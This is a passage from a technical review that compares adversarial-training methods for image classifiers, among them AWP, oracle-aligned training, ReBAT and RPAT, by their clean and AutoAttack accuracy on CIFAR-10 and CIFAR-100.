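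Addepalli and colleagues also added the augmentation and weight averaging to AWP, and reported the improved baseline wherever this helped. On CIFAR-100 with PreActResNet-18, these additions raised AWP's clean accuracy from 58.9% to 62.1%, about the same as the 62.0% for oracle-aligned training. Oracle-aligned training kept most of its advantage under AutoAttack, with 27.1% accuracy against AWP's 25.7% for attacks of 8/255, and 10.1% against 8.6% for attacks of 16/255. Differences within the ablation are less likely to come from augmentation or averaging, because its versions share the same augmentation and averaging.

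Newer methods have slightly better results at the standard budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues added robust alignment to ReBAT and trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% under AutoAttack. RPAT, a 2025 method in the same comparison, had 82.3% and 50.8%. The oracle-aligned ResNet-18, a similar network, had 80.2% and 50.9%. Wang and colleagues' comparison covers only attacks of 8/255 and leaves out oracle-aligned training, so it doesn't test the results at 16/255.
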